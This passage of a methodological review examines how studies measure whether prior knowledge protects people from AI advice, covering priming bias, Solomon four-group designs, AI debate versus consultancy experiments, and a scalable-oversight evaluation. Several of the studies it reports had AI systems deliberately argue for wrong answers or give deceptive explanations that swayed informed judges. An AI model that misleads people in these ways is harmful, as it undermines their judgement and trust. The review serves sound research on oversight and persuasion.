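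Answering first seems to have made the radiologists stick to their own diagnoses more than it improved their judgement. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are small for a study of 19 people. But the AI was more accurate overall than either group, and the radiologists who had already recorded a diagnosis often spent little time on its output.

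Answering first also seems to have lowered participants' opinion of the AI. Those who answered first rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, while the other group rated it 4.2, although both groups took about the same time. A researcher who measures trust with a questionnaire may therefore get lower scores by asking for initial answers.

According to Fogliato and colleagues, one earlier experiment with lay people found slightly better predictions when participants answered first, and another found no difference.

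Answering first doesn't always stop people from moving towards the AI's answer. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 raters put probabilities on the answers to four specialised questions and then chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. It rose even when the AI was wrong, though by less. In the same team's experiment with GPT-4, raters became more confident in the AI's answer after researching the question online, even when that answer was wrong. The confirmation bias in these experiments favoured the AI's answer rather than the rater's first one.

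Everyone in both experiments gave an initial estimate, so the experiments can't show what would have happened without one. They do show that an initial estimate is not enough to stop people from deferring. The contrast with the radiologists may come from how committed people were to their first answers. The raters who talked to GPT-3.5 were initially right only 55% of the time on two-option questions, so many were guessing, and a guess is easy to abandon. If so, asking first will have its largest effect on people with firm views, including the informed raters the researcher wants to identify.

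### When the AI has already answered

Asking about knowledge after the advice avoids these effects but creates another problem. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people film questions along with AI answers that were almost always wrong. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The table shows how often people declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Where money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

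| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: pre-recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any money at stake | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers always on screen | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Money made people somewhat more willing to admit ignorance in the last two experiments, but they still admitted it far less often than people without the AI.

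In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, with no money at stake, people without the AI declined 35% of the questions, got 27% right and got 38% wrong. People who saw the AI's answers on screen declined 1%, got 7% right and got 92% wrong. A researcher who took these responses as a measure of prior knowledge would conclude that the first group was largely ignorant and the second firmly misinformed, even though random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded these responses during the task, but a later knowledge check would probably have the same problem, because people who have just adopted an answer are unlikely to report that they don't know it.

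The same experiments suggest that even asking for a confidence rating can change behaviour. Without the AI or money, people declined to answer 17% of the questions in the second experiment, which asked them to rate their confidence after each one, and 32% in the third, which dropped the ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing, but they recruited separately for each experiment, so the participants may also have differed.

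Sorting participants by something that the experiment has changed causes post-treatment bias. Of the 100 invented raters from the first section, 40 know the answer, 30 follow the AI, and 30 ignore it and guess. Right advice raises accuracy among the 60 who don't know from 50% to 75%. But suppose the researcher checks their knowledge afterwards with a test that lucky guessers fail. The 30 who followed the AI pass, because it has taught them the answer. Only the 30 guessers still count as uninformed, and half of them are right, the same share as among the 60 uninformed raters in the group without AI. The AI appears to have had no effect on people who didn't know the answer, because the researcher has counted everyone it helped as informed. Dropping raters who pass such a test would introduce the same error.

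### Priming against post-treatment bias

*Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2024) analyses this dilemma for survey experiments in general. Researchers often want to know whether a treatment's effect depends on some characteristic of the person, called a moderator. If they ask about the moderator before the treatment, the question may prime people, changing how they respond to what follows. If they ask afterwards, the treatment may change the answer.

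In a study of AI advice, the treatment is the advice, the moderator is prior knowledge, and the outcome could be whether the rater ends up with the right answer. The quantity of interest is

difference = effect of advice on informed raters − effect of advice on uninformed raters.

To calculate it without bias, the researcher needs to know what each rater knew before the advice and how that rater would have answered if nobody had asked about that knowledge. No one can observe both for the same person, because measuring the knowledge requires asking about it before the advice.

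Blackwell and colleagues therefore calculated bounds, the smallest and largest values that fit the data. With no assumptions beyond random assignment, asking first doesn't narrow the range of possible differences at all. The priming question might in principle have reversed everyone's response, so each effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, and the difference anywhere from −200 to +200. Asking afterwards is not much better, since the bounds always include at least the range from −100 to +100.

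Three assumptions can narrow them:

- Priming monotonicity means that asking first can push the outcome in only one direction. It might make some raters more accurate, for example, but nobody less so.
- Moderator monotonicity means that asking afterwards can shift the measured moderator in only one direction. Right advice might make raters seem better informed but never worse informed. For wrong advice, the researcher could assume the reverse.
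- A stable moderator under control means that people in the control group would give the same answer about the moderator before or after. This is plausible if they receive neither advice nor feedback.

Suppose a study of the invented raters collects initial answers and finds that wrong advice lowers accuracy among the uninformed ones from 50% to 25%. If asking first can only raise accuracy, the advice's effect without asking first lies between −50 and +25 percentage points. Bounds of this kind always include zero, so this assumption alone can't establish that the advice does harm when raters aren't asked first.

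A limit on the amount of priming is more useful. Let θ be the largest share of raters, with or without advice, whose final answer changes because the researcher asked first. Under priming monotonicity, the bounds are

effect within a group = estimate ± θ

difference between groups = estimate ± 2θ.

If θ is 10%, the effect on uninformed raters lies between −35 and −15 points. The estimated effect of wrong advice on informed raters is zero in this example, so the estimated difference between the groups is 25 points, and the true difference lies between 5 and 45 points. The finding that informed raters are better protected holds only if θ is below 12.5%.

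Researchers can also randomise whether participants are asked about the moderator before or after the treatment. Blackwell and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Horowitz and Klaus on voters in Kenya's Rift Valley. Participants heard either a generic campaign speech or one that also raised land rights. Horowitz and Klaus wanted to know whether the land appeal worked better on people who felt insecure about their own land, and they randomised whether the question about land security came before or after the speech. Ordinary estimates suggested the appeal gained 25 to 50 points more support among insecure voters than among secure ones.

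If researchers randomize whether they ask the question before or after the treatment, the people who answer before it reveal the true share with each value of the moderator. This narrows the bounds when combined with the other assumptions. Random timing also lets researchers check some of those assumptions. In Kenya, people who heard the generic speech gave almost the same average answer whether they were asked before or after it, as the assumption of a stable moderator requires. But individual answers can change without changing the average if the changes cancel out. Random timing alone can't show whether the difference between the groups is positive or negative.

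The Kenyan result was less sensitive to priming than to post-treatment bias. Leaving sampling error aside, priming would have had to affect about 20% of respondents, all in the same direction, before the estimate from people who answered early could reach zero. The estimate from people who answered late could be zero if only 7% of them had changed their answer about land. An AI that answers the questions in the knowledge check could easily affect more than 7% of raters, so a researcher who has to choose has a reason to ask first.

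Some evidence suggests that priming is rarely a serious problem. Blackwell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sheagley and Clifford, who repeated several political experiments and measured the moderators either just before the treatment or in an earlier survey wave. Treatment effects and the differences between groups were similar either way. *Where to place sensitive questions* also found that measures of prejudice changed little with their position in a survey. Sheagley and Clifford warned against applying their result to every kind of study, and Blackwell and colleagues treat the absence of priming as a strong assumption that researchers have to defend in each new study.

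The warning matters for AI advice because a rater who answers a quiz question before seeing the AI's answer has already taken a position on that question, and has to abandon it to accept a correction. This makes an initial answer an unusual moderator. By comparison, stating a party preference before reading about foreign aid doesn't require someone to take a position on foreign aid.

### Asking earlier, or asking something else

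One remedy, suggested by Sheagley and Clifford's earlier survey wave, is to test raters' knowledge days or weeks before they see the AI. By then they may have forgotten their answers and feel less need to defend them. However, some raters won't return, and others may look up the answers. Raters may also learn or forget things during a long gap. Priming may not wear off either, since Blackwell and colleagues cite research in which some effects lasted for weeks.

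A separate sample that answers the questions without AI can't identify the informed raters in the main study, but it does let the researcher compare questions. If the AI affects only people who don't know the answer, then

effect on a question = (1 − share who know the answer) × effect on uninformed raters.

Suppose that wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 points on a question that 20% of people know and by 10 points on one that 60% know. Both results imply a 25-point effect on uninformed raters. The method needs many questions and a separate sample from the same population as the main one. It also assumes that uninformed raters are equally easy to mislead on every question, which may be false because a wrong answer to an obscure question may sound more plausible than a wrong answer to a familiar one.

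Related questions are another substitute. Before a question about one surgical complication, raters could answer one about a different complication. They wouldn't commit themselves to an answer on the test question, though they might still start thinking about the subject. The main drawback is that some raters would be misclassified. If half of the raters are informed and the related question sorts 70% of each group correctly, a true 30-point difference between the groups will look like 12 points. General ability is an even weaker guide. Recchia and colleagues found that accuracy in their experiment with GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at logical syllogisms.

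### The Solomon four-group design

None of these substitutes measures how much giving an initial answer changes the effect of advice. The Solomon four-group design measures this by randomly assigning raters to four groups, which cover every combination of giving an initial answer or not and receiving AI advice or not. The percentages below are invented to illustrate raters' final accuracy when the advice is wrong.

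| | No AI | Wrong advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| No initial answer | 70% | 50% | −20 |

The contrast that isolates the effect of asking is

(advice − no advice, with an initial answer) − (advice − no advice, without one) = −10 − (−20) = 10 points.

In this example, asking first halves the harm done by wrong advice. Comparing only the two groups that received advice would also give 10 points here, but that comparison would be misleading if answering twice improved accuracy even without the AI. The group that answers twice without advice makes it possible to check for this, and also shows how often people change their minds on their own.

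Adding correct advice would help separate the two explanations for the effect of asking. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy from 70% to 90% among raters who give no initial answer. If accuracy rises just as much among those who answer first, asking has helped them judge the advice. If it rises only to 80%, they are resisting good and bad advice equally, as commitment predicts.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran experiments with this structure on political opinions. They repeated six well-known studies in three samples of American adults, totalling 13,163 people, and randomised whether participants gave an opinion before the treatment as well as after it. Three of the studies compared separate groups, so they had the same four cells as a Solomon design. In one of these, the treatment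 group was told that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 among Prolific participants who had not given an earlier opinion, but by only 0.068 among those who had.

Asking first shrank the effect in all nine comparisons from these three studies, by between 10% and 56%, with an average of about a quarter. Only some of the individual reductions were statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The other three studies showed everyone two versions of a question, and asking both shrank the effect in seven of nine comparisons. These results don't contradict Sheagley and Clifford, who varied when people answered questions about their general characteristics, whereas Jordan and colleagues asked for an opinion on the issue that the treatment was about to address. Asking for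 an initial answer in a study of AI advice is closer to what Jordan and colleagues did. However, opinions have no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people rejected good information or became more careful.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most survey experiments, because earlier answers remove much of the random variation between people. They cite an estimate that detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 participants without an earlier answer and between 200 and 600 with one. Asking first is useful for testing whether advice has any effect, but less so for measuring how large overreliance is among people who use AI without first writing down their own answer.

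A Solomon design gives up much of this saving because half of its raters provide no initial answer. It also has to detect a difference between two effects. With one decision per rater, a study would need about 2,860 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point contrast in the example. The design also can't show how asking affects informed raters in particular, because nobody knows who is informed in the groups that give no initial answer.

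Research teams that often use the same kind of task could run the four groups once and apply the result to later studies. In the invented results, accuracy after wrong advice was 60% when raters gave an initial answer and 50% when they didn't, so asking must have changed the final answers of at least 10% of raters. When calculating bounds for a later study that asks everyone first, the teams could not defend a value of θ below 10%.

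## Does knowing the answer protect people from a misleading AI?

Whether researchers should exclude raters who already know the answer depends largely on whether a misleading AI can change their minds. A study that excludes them misses part of the harm if the AI can, but loses little if it can't, because those raters would only dilute the average effect.

In the invented group of 100 raters, wrong advice cut the number of right answers from 70 to 55, and all 15 losses came from people who didn't know the answer. Suppose the AI also persuades 10 of the 40 informed raters to answer wrongly. The group then loses 25 right answers, but a study restricted to the 60 uninformed raters would still find only 15 of those losses.

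Some of the evidence so far suggests that knowledge protects people fairly well. In a study by Kim and colleagues, specialists reading brain scans dismissed as many harmless features with the AI's false alarms on screen as without them. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept a right answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it. But a chatbot that argues, cites sources and answers objections gives people more reason to doubt what they know than a mark on a scan does.

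### Talking judges out of a right answer

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied arguments of this kind about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges based on their beliefs and how carefully they responded. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

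The researchers used 121 claims, some true and some false, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and then answered again. Some sessions were debates between two copies of the model, and the rest were consultancies. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, and the judges had no access to the sources. There were 448 usable sessions of each type, lasting about 11 minutes each.

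| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the researchers did not assign them to the two protocols at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also had practice by then. Accuracy before the debates was about the same as before the consultancies, so the chosen judges probably didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have weighed arguments more carefully.

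Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage was larger among mainstream judges (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points). This difference was not statistically significant in their interaction test (p = 0.13), so the two groups may have benefited equally.

Whether knowledge protects people is easier to see when the consultancy sessions are separated by the judge's initial answer and the consultant's side. The overall result is little help, because a consultant who is right half the time and equally convincing on either side will pull any group's accuracy towards 50%.

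| Initial answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Ended right, all | Ended right, mainstream | Ended right, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Judges who started out right ended up wrong in half of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges changed their answer about 60% of the time when the consultant disagreed with them.

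Some of the judges who gave in to a wrong consultant must have given up a guess rather than something they knew. Judges also abandoned a right answer in 14 of the 135 sessions where the consultant was right and agreed with them. Someone who knows an answer has no reason to drop it after hearing a case for it, so these judges were probably guessing or not paying attention.

Because the consultant's side was random, the best measure of its influence on judges who started out right is the 40-point gap between 89.6% and 49.3%. The corresponding gap for judges who started out wrong is 56 points, so judges who started out right were somewhat harder to sway.

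### How many of the judges knew?

The standard correction for guessing roughly indicates whether the judges who moved had known the answer. An initial accuracy of 61% implies that about 23 judges in 100 knew the answer and 38 guessed it correctly. By this estimate, only about 37% of the judges who started out right knew the answer.

If the consultant never swayed informed judges and influenced lucky guessers as much as unlucky ones, the 56-point gap would apply only to the 63% of initially correct judges who were guessing. The expected gap among all initially correct judges would then be 35 points. If knowledge gave no protection, the expected gap would be 56 points. The actual gap of 40 is closer to full protection, but with 275 sessions from 68 people, the data can't firmly exclude either possibility.

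This calculation assumes that no one firmly believed a wrong answer, which is doubtful because the study recruited half of its judges for their sceptical views. It also assumes that all informed judges were equally sure. The results by initial confidence allow a more detailed analysis.

| Initial confidence | Right → wrong, consultancy | Right → wrong, debate | Wrong → right, consultancy | Wrong → right, debate |
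|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100) | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

Each percentage is a share of the judges who started out right or wrong at that level of confidence. Confident judges who started out right were more likely to stay right than unsure judges, but more than a quarter of them still ended up wrong after a consultancy.

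The risk from a consultant who argues for the wrong answer is higher than the table suggests, because about half of the consultants argued for the right one. Across all levels of confidence, 31% of judges who started out right ended up wrong after a consultancy, and this rose to 51% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. If the same ratio holds for confident judges, such a consultant changed the minds of about 44% of those who started out right.

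Confidence did reflect some knowledge. The rates in the table and the final accuracy at each level imply that judges with low confidence started out right about half the time, as they would by guessing, and judges with strong confidence about 68% of the time. By the same correction for guessing, slightly over half of the confident right answers came from people who knew. If all of those people had resisted, nearly every confident guesser who met a wrong consultant would have had to give in. It seems more likely that the AI changed the minds of some judges who knew the answer, although this estimate combines several rough steps.

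General knowledge of the subject did not protect judges from being misled. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 40% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 61% for sceptics. A person can be certain that masks work without knowing how a cloth mask compares with a surgical one, and in this experiment such people were fairly easy to persuade either way.

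However, the sceptics weren't better at spotting errors. Whether the consultant argued for the right or wrong answer made a difference of 27 points for sceptics who started out right and 44 points for those who started out wrong. For mainstream judges, the differences were 52 and 68 points. Sceptics were harder to persuade in either direction, which protected them from wrong consultants but also made right ones less useful to them.

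### When hardly anyone knows the answer

Carro and colleagues used a much stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.5, in their newer experiments, with questions about obscure science and technology. They analysed responses from 507 people in five experiments. Judges in the COVID-19 study could have learned during one session to distrust the AI in the next, but in these experiments each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

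Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate experiment, as mentioned earlier, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy experiment. Two of the other experiments provide further evidence about debate because people judged a debate before discussing it in a group. The fifth experiment asked a different question after the debate, so it can't show who changed their mind. The table shows changes of answer before any discussion.

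| Experiment | Judges | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |

After a consultancy, judges switched away from right answers about as often as wrong ones. Their initial accuracy was 51%, so very few of them could have known the answer, and people who are guessing have no more reason to keep a right answer than a wrong one. The 44% figure therefore shows how easily a consultant sways people who don't know the answer. It isn't evidence that knowledge fails to protect people who do.

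A correct view of the general topic may have helped a little. Among judges who started with the right answer, 11 of the 29 with a correct general view ended up wrong after a consultancy, compared with 7 of the 12 with an incorrect one. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, so its advantage was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. These judges weren't better informed, so something other than prior knowledge must have protected them, most likely the opposing debater. A judge who starts with the right answer always hears someone defend it in a debate, but not when a consultant argues for the wrong answer.

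Judges' starting accuracy differed by ten points between the two main experiments, which makes the results hard to compare. Judges who start at 41% have more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose than judges who start at 51%. They would also tend to move up towards 50% on a second attempt because of regression to the mean. The difference arose partly because the consultancy group included 48 people with a correct general view and 32 with a mistaken one, while the debate group had 47 and 45.

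We can use the rates of change in the table to estimate what would have happened if both groups had started at the same level.

| Starting accuracy | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual (41.3% and 51.3%) | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Both at 41.3% | 57.6% | 47.3% |
| Both at 51.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

Comparing gains exaggerates debate's advantage. The debate group gained 16.3 points and the other group lost 2.5, a difference of about 19, but the difference would have been only 10 to 14 points if both groups had started at the same score. Comparing final scores understates the advantage, because those differed by only 9 points.

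The other experiments give mixed support to these estimates. Among people who later discussed the debate with one another, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, consistent with the table. Among those who later talked to two AIs, it rose only from 50.5% to 54.3%. In the three debate experiments combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points from the main experiment.

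Comparisons between debate and consultancy also assume that similar people took part in each. Carro and colleagues recruited separately for the five experiments and changed the pay as they went. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour in the main debate experiment and £11.48 in consultancy, and better-paid judges may have read more carefully. Still, the gap between losing 44% of right answers and losing 11% is large for a difference in pay to explain.

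Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy, so a final confidence rating would be a poor way to tell who was informed. The debates raised it less, from 58 to 68.

### People who feel knowledgeable

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) seems to suggest that knowledge can make people easier to mislead. In the study, 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, GPT-3 labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation.

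A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

Participants also rated how much they knew about each topic. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people who said they knew more believed the headline more (by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, p = 0.02). For true headlines, or when people saw only a wrong verdict, self-rated knowledge made no significant difference.

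Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be overconfident, but there are other possible explanations. According to the paper, participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline, but they rated each headline twice, and it isn't clear whether the knowledge question came before or after the AI's explanation. If it came afterwards, believing the explanation may have made people feel knowledgeable, rather than feeling knowledgeable leading them to believe it.

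The finding could also be a fluke. The researchers examined self-rated knowledge, trust in AI and scores on a reflective thinking test, each for several combinations of headline (true or false) and verdict (explained or unexplained). With that many tests, one result at p = 0.02 is not surprising.

A more direct test would use the initial ratings to count how many people who first rated a false headline as definitely false changed their minds after a deceptive explanation. A firm, correct initial rating is better evidence of knowledge than a general claim to know about the topic.

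Such a test needs a reliable answer key, because a mistake in the key makes informed people look gullible. One of the paper's example trivia items is the statement that the black box in a plane is black. The paper lists it as true, and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange. Anyone who knew this and agreed with the AI would count as misled. (The analysis of self-rated knowledge used headlines, so this item did not affect it.)

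People may also be able to protect themselves without knowing the answer. Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the AI's verdict. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation failed this check. Some participants may have noticed that an argument didn't support its conclusion, which they could have done even on topics they knew nothing about.

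### Catching the AI out

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues had an answer key and a randomised control group, but it didn't collect participants' answers before they saw Claude's arguments. It therefore can't show whether the deceptive arguments misled only people who were guessing or also some who had been fairly sure of the right answer.

The experiment offers indirect evidence about knowledge because each person answered ten questions with the same persuader. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a case, 60.5% of answers matched the side Claude argued for, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For DeepSeek v3, the other AI they tested, the figures were 57.4% and 67.0%.

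Knowing one answer may therefore protect people on later questions whose answers they don't know, because they catch the AI in a mistake and then give its arguments less weight. Over the ten questions, agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when Claude was deceptive, but did not fall significantly when it was truthful.

People who stay 80% confident against a fluent opponent may be hard to persuade in general, which could also explain why they later agreed with the AI less. The results for human persuaders make this less likely. When people stayed confident against a human who argued for the wrong answer, their later agreement hardly changed (59.1% compared with 60.0%). It isn't clear why people would learn to doubt an AI but not a human. The humans wrote shorter messages, averaging 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70, so there may have been fewer mistakes for people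 to notice.

This kind of learning complicates studies that ask each rater many questions. A rater who knows the answer to question 2, and so sees that the AI is wrong, becomes more suspicious of it on question 3. If a researcher discards only the responses to questions whose answers raters already knew, the later responses affected by this suspicion stay in the data. Raters who get only one question can't learn this way, so a single-question study may overstate how often regular users of an AI would believe its mistakes.

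Claude's tone may be one reason why people give up right answers. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words that express absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than human persuaders did. People agreed more with persuaders who used such words often. Someone who is fairly sure of a fact may give way to an opponent who seems to have no doubts. But the researchers only counted words, and persuaders who use many of them may also write differently in other ways.

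### Opinions have no answer key

Much of the research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions, and several studies have compared people who know more with people who know less. These studies can't show whether knowing the answer protects people, because their questions have no correct answer.

Suppose two people rate their support for paying college athletes at 40 out of 100, and both read an AI's argument in favour. One moves to 60. They may have learned a relevant fact, or they may have been manipulated by slick writing. The other stays at 40, perhaps because they know a good counter-argument or perhaps because they refused to listen. A researcher can't tell which from the ratings alone. On a factual question, the researcher could check which person ended up closer to the truth, but this question has no correct rating to compare them with.

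In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

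The paper also reports that this pattern held regardless of prior knowledge of the policy. The researchers tested whether the label's effect differed between people who knew more and people who knew less. Everyone in the study read a message, but the reported tests don't compare how far it moved people with different levels of knowledge, so the result isn't evidence that knowledge fails to protect people from persuasion.

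Even the result about labels is uncertain for people who rated their own knowledge as high. Among them, an AI label changed support by an estimated −3.2 points compared with a human label (95% confidence interval −11.9 to 5.6). The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have settled views, so that the messages could change opinions. This was sensible for a study of labels, but it left few participants whose knowledge could have protected them.

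*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasion varied between people. The researchers randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. On average, voters moved 3.5 points towards the model's position. The whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, which shifted opinions by more than 10 points. They detected no effect when the model talked naturally.

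The researchers expected less informed voters to be easier to persuade, but found no difference by news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with language models. None of these measures what a person knows about the issue being discussed. Someone who follows the news every day may still know nothing about drug imports. Voters moved less when the model argued against their own party, which suggests that commitment to a party made them harder to persuade, whether or not they knew the facts.

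Hackenburg and colleagues did measure knowledge of the issue itself, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more. But that lead is the difference between AI and human persuaders, so it doesn't measure how much knowledge protects people against AI. If knowledge protected people equally against both, the lead could be the same among well-informed and less-informed people, even if the protection was strong.

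Researchers could make political studies more informative by including factual questions. For example, an argument for paying college athletes might state how much money college sports bring in, with a false figure in some versions. People could estimate the amount before and after reading the argument. Researchers could then see whether people who knew the true figure rejected the false one, regardless of what they thought about the policy.

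### Arguments people have heard before

Well-informed people may also seem resistant to an argument because it has already persuaded them. If they heard it in the news before the study, the experiment measures only the effect of hearing it again. The political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper called this problem pretreatment in a 2012 article about experiments on political communication.

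Suppose an argument moves people by 10 points the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. Among people who follow the issue closely, 70% have already heard it, compared with 20% of everyone else. In an experiment, the average effect will be 3 points among those who follow the issue closely and 8 among everyone else. The well-informed group will look much harder to persuade, even though the argument works equally well on both groups at first hearing, because most of its members had already shifted their views before the experiment.

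An average effect of zero could therefore mean either that people rejected the argument or that they accepted it long ago. A control group can't show which, because random assignment gives both groups the same share of people who have heard the argument before. People's initial opinions may offer a clue. If well-informed people lean towards the argument's conclusion before the experiment, they may have accepted the argument earlier, but they may also lean that way for other reasons.

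Controlling for prior beliefs can also hide factual errors that people learned from an earlier chatbot. A person who asked a chatbot a medical question last month and got a wrong answer will enter a study already believing it. If the study's AI gives the same wrong answer, the person's belief doesn't change, and the researcher records no effect. The person is counted as misinformed from the start, so the results don't show the harm the first chatbot did.

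Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing issues that have had little coverage, as Gallegos and colleagues did. They can also ask participants whether they have heard a particular argument, although people often forget where they got an idea. Invented stories avoid the problem entirely, but nobody knows anything about them beforehand, so researchers testing whether prior knowledge protects people would have to teach participants the facts first.

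### Studies of people who start out wrong

Some studies admit only people who hold a misconception. This design is a good way to test whether an AI can correct false beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with GPT-4 produced a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories. But this design can't show whether knowledge protects people from a misleading AI, because none of the participants start out knowing the truth.

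The results may not even roughly show how well people who do know the truth would resist a misleading AI. Someone with a false belief may have picked it up casually and have few reasons for it, while someone with a true belief may remember the evidence. But people who believe in a conspiracy theory may have spent years collecting arguments for it, whereas most people who accept that astronauts landed on the Moon have never had to defend that view. An AI that corrects 40% of the believers might therefore mislead far more or far fewer than 40% of everyone else.

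To find out whether knowing the answer protects people, the researchers would also have to recruit people who already know it and have the AI argue against it. They would need a second group of informed people who hear either no argument or an argument for the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, one judge in ten abandoned a right answer even after a consultant argued for it. Without the second group, the researchers would have attributed such changes to the misleading AI.

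## What dropping informed raters does to the estimate

The average effect of AI advice combines its effect on raters who know the answer with its effect on those who don't:

average effect = p × effect on informed raters + (1 − p) × effect on uninformed raters,

where p is the share of raters who are informed. A researcher who drops the informed raters estimates only the effect on the uninformed ones. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, including the group of people it refers to. Dropping informed raters changes the estimand, so two studies of the same AI can report different effects and both be right.

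For the 100 hypothetical raters, the average effect of wrong advice is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−25) = −15 points. A researcher who dropped the informed raters would report −25 points, even if the AI had also misled some of the informed raters.

A hospital needs the average effect to predict its doctors' extra mistakes, with p set to the share of doctors who would have known the answer anyway. Researchers studying scalable oversight need the effect on uninformed raters.

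### Putting a dropped rater back

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the four people whose MMLU results Bowman and colleagues kept gained 18.2 points from the AI's help. Including the fifth person, whom they left out for scoring 84% alone, raises unaided accuracy from 57.2% to

(4 × 57.2 + 84) ÷ 5 = 62.6%.

Bowman and colleagues didn't report the fifth person's score with the AI, so any value for it is an assumption. The table shows how the average benefit for all five people depends on that value.

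| Assumed score of the dropped rater with the AI | Average benefit for all five |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17.8 points |
| 84%, the same as alone | 14.6 points |
| 65.6%, the AI's best score by itself | 10.9 points |
| 57.2%, the AI's score when asked plainly | 9.2 points |

The AI helps on average in every row, so the exclusion doesn't overturn the main finding. But if the fifth person gained nothing, leaving them out made the benefit look a quarter larger than it was. On the QuALITY reading test, for example, including them would lower the benefit from 28.2 to 22.6 points. If they deferred to the AI, leaving them out made the benefit look up to twice as large as it was.

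Leaving out the strongest rater, however, shrinks the lead that people with the AI had over the AI alone. On MMLU, that lead was 9.8 points, but it would have been 11.5 with a fifth person scoring 84%.

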